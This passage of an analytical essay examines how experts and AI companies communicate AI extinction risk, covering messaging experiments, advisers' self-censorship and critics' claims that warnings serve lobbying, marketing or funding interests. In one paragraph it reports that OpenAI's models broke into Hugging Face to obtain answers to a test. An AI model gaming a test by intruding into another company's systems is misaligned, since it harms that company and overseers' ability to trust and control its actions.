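If bluntness had put newcomers off, some of those 15 should have become less worried. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, so they were unlikely to be put off by it. No comparison group heard a milder talk, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers. Forty people answered only the first survey, and anyone the talk annoyed could easily be among them.

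Larger experiments found that talk of extinction is poor at getting people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people, and existential risk was the least effective theme. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Social Change Lab, a British research group, in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. (These are points on a scale, so 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act.)

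People can fully believe a warning about extinction and still not know what to do about it, but if a data centre is planned nearby, they can attend a meeting about it. The trial therefore supports starting a campaign with data centres, but it doesn't justify an expert hiding a fear of extinction from a government minister. Some campaigners hope to move on from data centres to extinction risk. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance may get existential risk onto the agenda.

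According to the same essay, Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain and found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms. The results are evidence against one common reason for mild wording, the fear that talk of extinction will distract the public from harms that are already happening.

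Researchers could test whether frankness reduces credibility by randomly assigning officials to see the same expert give either a mild or a blunt warning. They could then ask the officials how competent and honest the expert seemed and whether they would invite the expert back. Officials are more important to study than the public because most advisers who choose mild words are trying to keep the attention of a few hundred officials.

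No one has run that experiment, so the best evidence is what happened to people who spoke openly. More than 100 British politicians have signed ControlAI's statement on extinction risk, according to a commenter on *You're an AI expert not an influencer*. They are a minority, but they endorsed a claim that advisers had thought too strange to mention. Hubinger said in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone, and he still had his job in late November. Tyre predicted in 2023 that the subject would become much less strange if 50 people from AI companies, funders and research institutes openly said the risk of extinction was above 10%. Speaking frankly is probably less risky now than when Leahy and Alfour wrote, as Soares's friend also suspected, so advice that was sound in 2023 may now be too cautious.

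### Sensible alone, misleading together

Even if each adviser is right to be mild, together they can misinform the government. Suppose an official consults ten experts and none of them mentions an AI takeover. The official assumes that an expert who was worried about it would bring it up half the time. If 80% of experts were worried, all ten would avoid the subject only 0.6% of the time. If 10% were worried, it would happen 60% of the time. Because the silence is about 100 times more likely in the second case, the official should treat it as evidence that few experts are worried. But if worried experts have all decided never to mention takeover, their silence gives no information about how many are worried.

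An expert who speaks frankly alone bears all the consequences and achieves little. If one expert out of ten is frank, the evidence still favours the reassuring conclusion by about 8 to 1, but if two are, it slightly favours the conclusion that most experts are worried. Each expert would therefore like somebody else to go first. The calculation also suggests that the problem is easier to solve than it looks, because a few frank experts can correct the official's mistake. But they must seem representative. If the two frank experts both work for MIRI, the official may decide that MIRI is unusual.

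Advisers can make this worse by discouraging each other from speaking frankly. Tyre suspected that people in policy felt pressure to reveal less of what they believed, because one person's strange remark could embarrass everyone. He thought they kept the range of respectable opinion from moving by all staying within it. The result resembles pluralistic ignorance, except that the advisers may know what their colleagues think, while the officials do not.

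*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that of 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI, one contained the word "takeover" and fewer than 1% explicitly mentioned existential risks. The essay says many organisations censor themselves, which may partly explain these figures. But most of the groups that write to the UN probably work on other subjects and have nothing to censor, so the figures are little evidence of how common self-censorship is. Still, a diplomat who read all the submissions would not guess that the median AI researcher gives extinction a 5% chance.

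Some organisations have tried to divide the work. One person told Tyre that their group wanted a new advocacy organisation to say what it believed and not to coordinate its message with theirs. This lets the cautious group keep its access to officials while the other gives the warning, but it works only if the cautious group doesn't call the other one extreme. Leahy and Alfour's most concrete complaint was that Amodei had used his company's scaling policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position.

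Joe Collman, another commenter, suggested that organisations state both what they would ideally like and what they are currently asking for. Karnofsky had done roughly this, and it did not require him to give up the compromise. The same approach could work for discussing risk. An adviser who wants to discuss biological weapons could add that an AI takeover worries them more, then return to the weapons. Saying so might still reduce the adviser's influence, but much less than a meeting devoted to the end of the world would.

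## Evidence that incentives reward exaggerating AI risk

Advisers who avoid the subject of extinction expect to lose influence if they raise it. Many critics of the AI industry think warnings of extinction instead benefit the people and companies who make them. In their view, the warnings help big companies win rules that burden their rivals, advertise the power of those companies' products, bring money and jobs to people who study the danger, and draw attention away from harms AI is already causing.

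Incentives can exaggerate the public's picture of AI risk even if nobody lies. Suppose 90 researchers honestly put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and another 10 put it at 32%, for an average of 5%. If donors, journalists and companies mostly seek out the ten, the public will hear 32%. Showing that the ten are sincere would not rebut this version of the charge.

### Rules that burden rivals

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, said some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* quotes him as calling the fear "a weapon for lobbyists".

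David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, made a similar charge in late 2026. Dario Amodei had proposed that the law require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside AI companies. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, Sacks called the proposal "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He objected that the makers of small custom models can't absorb such fixed costs as big companies can. Some people on the left share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

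The fixed-cost argument is sound when a law puts the same duties on small companies as on large ones. A compliance cost of $20 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and half of revenue for one with $40 million. But a law can exempt small companies, as California's SB 53 does by limiting its heaviest duties to developers with revenue above $500 million.

Amodei also proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. That would hurt the leading companies most. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that the analyst Dan Ives expected Meta and others to catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. OpenAI's proposal looks more useful to an incumbent. Its leaders suggested that companies prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of capability. A company already past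 a threshold when the law took effect might escape a test that its later rivals would face.

Ng's theory does not fit the largest technology companies in 2023 well, because most of their leaders played down the danger. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *WIRED* that year that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said AI was much more likely to save people than to destroy them. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg had tried in 2014 to get Elon Musk to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. OpenAI and Anthropic, which warned more loudly, were much smaller, but they sold access to their best models instead of giving them away, so they had the motive Ng described. By late 2026 Microsoft had changed its tone too, and its head of AI, Mustafa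 Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

A better test is whether companies lobby for the rules they request in public. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI may simply prefer one national law to many state laws. If Bores is right, his example weakens both OpenAI's credibility and Ng's theory, because a company hoping to burden its rivals should have welcomed mandatory audits.

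The table shows what some companies and their backers have recently spent on influence.

| Who paid | For what | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal lobbying | First half of 2026 | $2.22 million |
| Anthropic | Federal lobbying | First half of 2026 | $3.53 million |
| Google | Federal lobbying | First half of 2026 | About $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | Federal lobbying | First half of 2026 | About $5 million |
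| Meta | Lobbying in Washington | Third quarter of 2026 | $5.9 million |
| AI companies, executives and investors | Election groups | Before the 2026 midterms | Over $180 million |

The first four figures come from a *Financial Times* report that the Norwegian site digi.no summarised in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. OpenAI nearly doubled its spending and Anthropic nearly tripled its own, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years. Meta's figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Meta spent slightly more in three months than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in six.

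These totals don't show what the companies asked for. The *Financial Times* reported that they wanted to limit regulation and influence the rules on data centres and advanced models, but Anthropic may have tripled its budget to get stricter laws. The election money is even harder to interpret, because Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) combines donations from Anthropic, which asks for binding rules, with those from the investor Marc Andreessen, who has long opposed many such rules.

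If the companies issued warnings to obtain regulation, they had obtained little by December 2026. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September call for a slowdown, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws, only a voluntary accord that the companies had signed at the White House. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's second set of proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

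A cynic could reply that companies lose nothing by asking for a law that won't pass. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested in September that the companies slow down by themselves, and that he wanted product liability, instead of a system of government approval, to discipline them. They had not been slowing down in June, when both OpenAI and Anthropic called for a global slowdown, released flagship models and filed to go public within the same fortnight, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026).

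This could be hypocrisy, or the companies could be afraid of slowing down alone, as Martin suggests in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Steps a company takes without waiting for its rivals are better evidence of sincerity. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks. Both steps presumably cost money, though Anthropic's delay was short.

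### Fear as advertising

Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, denied that his warning was a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, replied that an alarmist warning can also work as advertising, whether or not anyone intends it to. On this argument, the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and saying that a technology could end civilisation makes it sound powerful. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) argues more harshly that such warnings present the insiders' own work as supremely important and in need of unprecedented investment.

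Some financial analysts agreed that the warnings were good for business. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence told Peck (2026) that if AI is that dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy more of it to defend themselves. He also thought the attention was what a company would want before selling shares. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said the question of whether a company might end civilisation didn't come up in meetings.

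The argument is weaker for ordinary customers. Serazio studied more than 70 recent television commercials for AI and found themes including empowerment and efficiency. The advertisements promote AI for tasks such as organising a book club or writing a eulogy. Companies evidently don't think fear helps them sell chatbots to the public, so if it helps them sell anything, it is probably shares.

Investors reacted very differently once the warnings came with a proposal to slow down. Amodei proposed a slowdown on Saturday 12 September, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported it. On Monday Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, fell 3.4% and lost about $177 billion in value, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026). SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10%, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026).

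Oil prices and interest rates were also rising that day, so the slowdown proposal may not explain the whole fall. But Roytburg noted that shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which are among the chipmakers' biggest customers, rose that morning. The analyst Gil Luria thought that if progress slowed, such companies could stop building data centres and collect the profits from those they already had. Rising oil prices don't obviously explain why chipmakers would fall while these customers rose.

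A company that says its product might kill everyone may therefore attract investors, but adding that it should build the product more slowly for that reason frightens many of them. A company interested only in advertising would make only the first statement. Altman made both, and he also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale, though he may have had other reasons to wait.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that cybersecurity was likely to become AI's next major use and that people could defend against AI with AI, according to 第一财经. When the slowdown proposal arrived, he praised Coxon's courage but said the panic presented a false choice between fast innovation and safety. These may be his honest opinions, but they also match his company's interests, because Nvidia benefits when customers respond to a danger by buying more chips and loses sales when they respond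 by buying fewer.

Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares in November at $83 each, and the price closed 17% higher on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). The warnings didn't ruin the sale, but they may not have helped it either, since Singh said investors were focused on how fast AI companies' revenue had grown. The investor Paul Kedrosky said talk of doom could backfire if it led the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute everyone else's shares.

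The evidence about recruitment is mixed and mostly anecdotal. Company researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" in AI's power leave universities to join the leading companies, so talking about that power may attract staff. But such talk can also drive staff away, as it did Coxon, who left because of the danger.

People who resign are the hardest cases for the advertising theory to explain. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) summarises a discussion in which Anthony Ha, a TechCrunch editor, pointed out that Coxon had made a career sacrifice, unlike the executives who talk about risk and stay. There seem to be no public figures for what he gave up or kept. A hypothetical employee who resigns might keep $4 million in vested shares and lose $4 million in unvested ones. If the employee's warning raised the share price by 1%, the vested shares would gain $40,000, far less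 than the $4 million lost. The employee might still gain later from a book, a new employer or grateful donors.

### Paying people to worry

The critics' third argument concerns philanthropy. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites Timnit Gebru, formerly of Google, and the philosopher Émile Torres among the researchers who question the motives and incentives behind claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most tasks. Gebru and Torres trace both the race to build AGI and much of the fear of it to the same movements, which wealthy donors have supported. Someone whose salary comes from such donors might find it awkward to conclude that AI is safe.

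Funding for work on AI risk is small compared with what companies spend on making AI more capable. When Bowman wrote about underclaiming in 2021, one foundation had spent more than $200 million on catastrophic risks from AI. Martin cites a projection that spending on data centres and other AI equipment could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, or about $800 billion if GDP is $32 trillion. That would be about 4,000 times the foundation's total. Even if donors gave $2 billion a year to AI safety, the projected spending would be 400 times as much.

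This comparison isn't conclusive, because most of the $800 billion would go to chips and buildings, and people respond to the incentives of their own jobs. An engineer who trains models gets no bonus for becoming worried about extinction, but a nonprofit employee who studies it could lose funding by becoming less worried.

Surveys test more directly whether funding explains concern about AI risk. AI Impacts received money from donors interested in existential risk, but most of the researchers it surveyed don't work on safety, and the median respondent still gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Donor money may explain why some worried people can write about extinction full-time, but it doesn't easily explain why the worry is so common among people who don't receive it.

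### Distraction from present harms

In 2023 Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors responded to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and left out existing ones, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. Seymour also thinks the fear of extinction distracts people from damage that AI is already doing.

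Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the exaggeration to the field's name. John McCarthy and his colleagues coined "artificial intelligence" in a proposal for a summer research grant, and Bender says it was a marketing term even then. Using one name for programs that play chess, predict protein shapes and write text suggests that a single technology can do all of this. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, similarly argues that panic about rogue machine minds and utopian hype both rely on broken metaphors, which misdirect public concern.

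In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, people who read about existential risk became no less concerned about immediate harms, which counts against the simplest form of this argument. But those experiments measured readers' opinions, and a parliamentary committee has limited time, so a hearing on superintelligence could still take the place of one on biased hiring software. Silva found that papers on AI safety overtook papers on AI ethics, which fits this worry but could also have happened if both subjects grew and safety grew faster. A better test would be to count hearings, laws and grants before and after a burst of alarm, such as the one in September 2026.

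AI companies could benefit from distraction, since they would probably rather discuss extinction with shareholders than a recent security failure. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, told Peck that he worried far less about AI ending humanity than about operational or security failures that would cost investors money. He gave the example of CrowdStrike, whose market value fell sharply after it released a faulty software update. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed security failures. Another TechCrunch editor, Sean O'Kane, thought the recent incidents looked less like polished publicity than a sign that the companies were not fully in control of their models.

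### Disagreement without an accusation

People can reject the warnings without questioning anyone's motives. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has accused some AI executives of fearmongering, but his technical argument doesn't depend on that accusation. He thinks language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan, so making them larger won't produce human-level intelligence. He also sees no reason why an intelligent machine would want to dominate people unless somebody built it to, and he expects engineers to limit what such machines can pursue.

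Progress since then has weakened the first part of LeCun's case. In September 2026 OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, which takes a great deal of some kind of planning. LeCun could answer that proving theorems is different from acting in the physical world. The Hugging Face breach bears on the second part, since OpenAI's models attacked another company just to get the answers to a test and didn't need a wish to dominate anyone to do it. But LeCun could reasonably say that the breach shows what happens when designers leave the limits out.

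Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, disagree with the warnings in another way. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. For example, a superintelligent system might design a drug in an afternoon, but the clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found safe ways to shorten them. They think many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine will easily overcome such obstacles.

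Kapoor and colleagues don't dismiss the danger. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they are testing how close it is. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected papers that leading AI agents had written. Kapoor and colleagues believe AI is improving much faster at tasks whose answers are easy to check than at open-ended ones. They want many kinds of defence against AI's risks, above all a society that can withstand accidents and attacks, because they expect highly capable models to be widely available. Researchers who hold this view will sound milder than Hubinger about extinction because of what they believe, not out of timidity or tactics.

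### Both biases at once

A company can exaggerate what its product can do and understate the danger in the same announcement. Suppose it says its new agent can manage a firm's accounts unaided, but leaves out that the agent paid the wrong person in 1% of tests. The omission makes the agent look both more capable and safer than it is. Independent testing therefore matters for claims about both capability and safety. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue for such testing in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, which questions a claim Google made about its agents.

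Researchers can also overstate what models can do. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) says that some have credited AI systems with understanding, general reasoning or even sentience without good grounds, and lists causes ranging from badly designed tests to outright deception. Other researchers underclaim, as Bowman argued, and a reader who encounters both errors can't assume that they cancel out.

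Different speakers have reasons to exaggerate and play down different things. The table shows the behavior to expect from their incentives, though they may not always behave that way.

| Speaker and audience | Likely to overstate | Likely to understate |
|---|---|---|
| AI company to customers | What the product can do | How often it fails or misbehaves |
| AI company to investors | The power of future models | Failures that could bring lawsuits |
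| Chipmaker to investors | Threats that customers can fight with more AI | Dangers that call for building less |
| Safety nonprofit to donors | The chance of extinction | Signs that the danger is manageable |
| University researcher to colleagues | The faults of earlier methods | Dangers that colleagues consider science fiction |

An incentive to exaggerate makes a warning weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the warning false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and a company with nothing to gain would issue a warning 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Hearing the warning should raise the estimate to 50%. If the company profits from fear and would issue a warning 60% of the time even if the danger were not real, the estimate should rise only to about 14%. That is still above the original 10%, so the company's profits don't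 justify concluding that the danger is zero.

The critics have incentives as well. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors like him back the startups that he says regulation would harm. Ng co-founded two companies that teach people about AI, and LeCun now runs a company working on an alternative to today's language models. Kapoor and colleagues presented their position when they announced a new research organisation devoted to it. Hardly anyone who knows much about AI is free of financial interest, so rejecting claims on that basis would exclude nearly all informed views on its dangers, whether they warn of the dangers or play them down.

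How governments should respond to warnings about AI depends on whether the warnings are hype. The British politician Darren Jones tried to avoid the question of motives. He wrote that the debate ranged from fears about the end of humanity to claims of "marketing hype", and that "either way, governments must now step in", City AM reported. If the warnings are hype, governments should protect investors and customers from false claims. But the international treaty on superintelligence that Jones wants makes sense only if there is a fair chance that the warnings are true.
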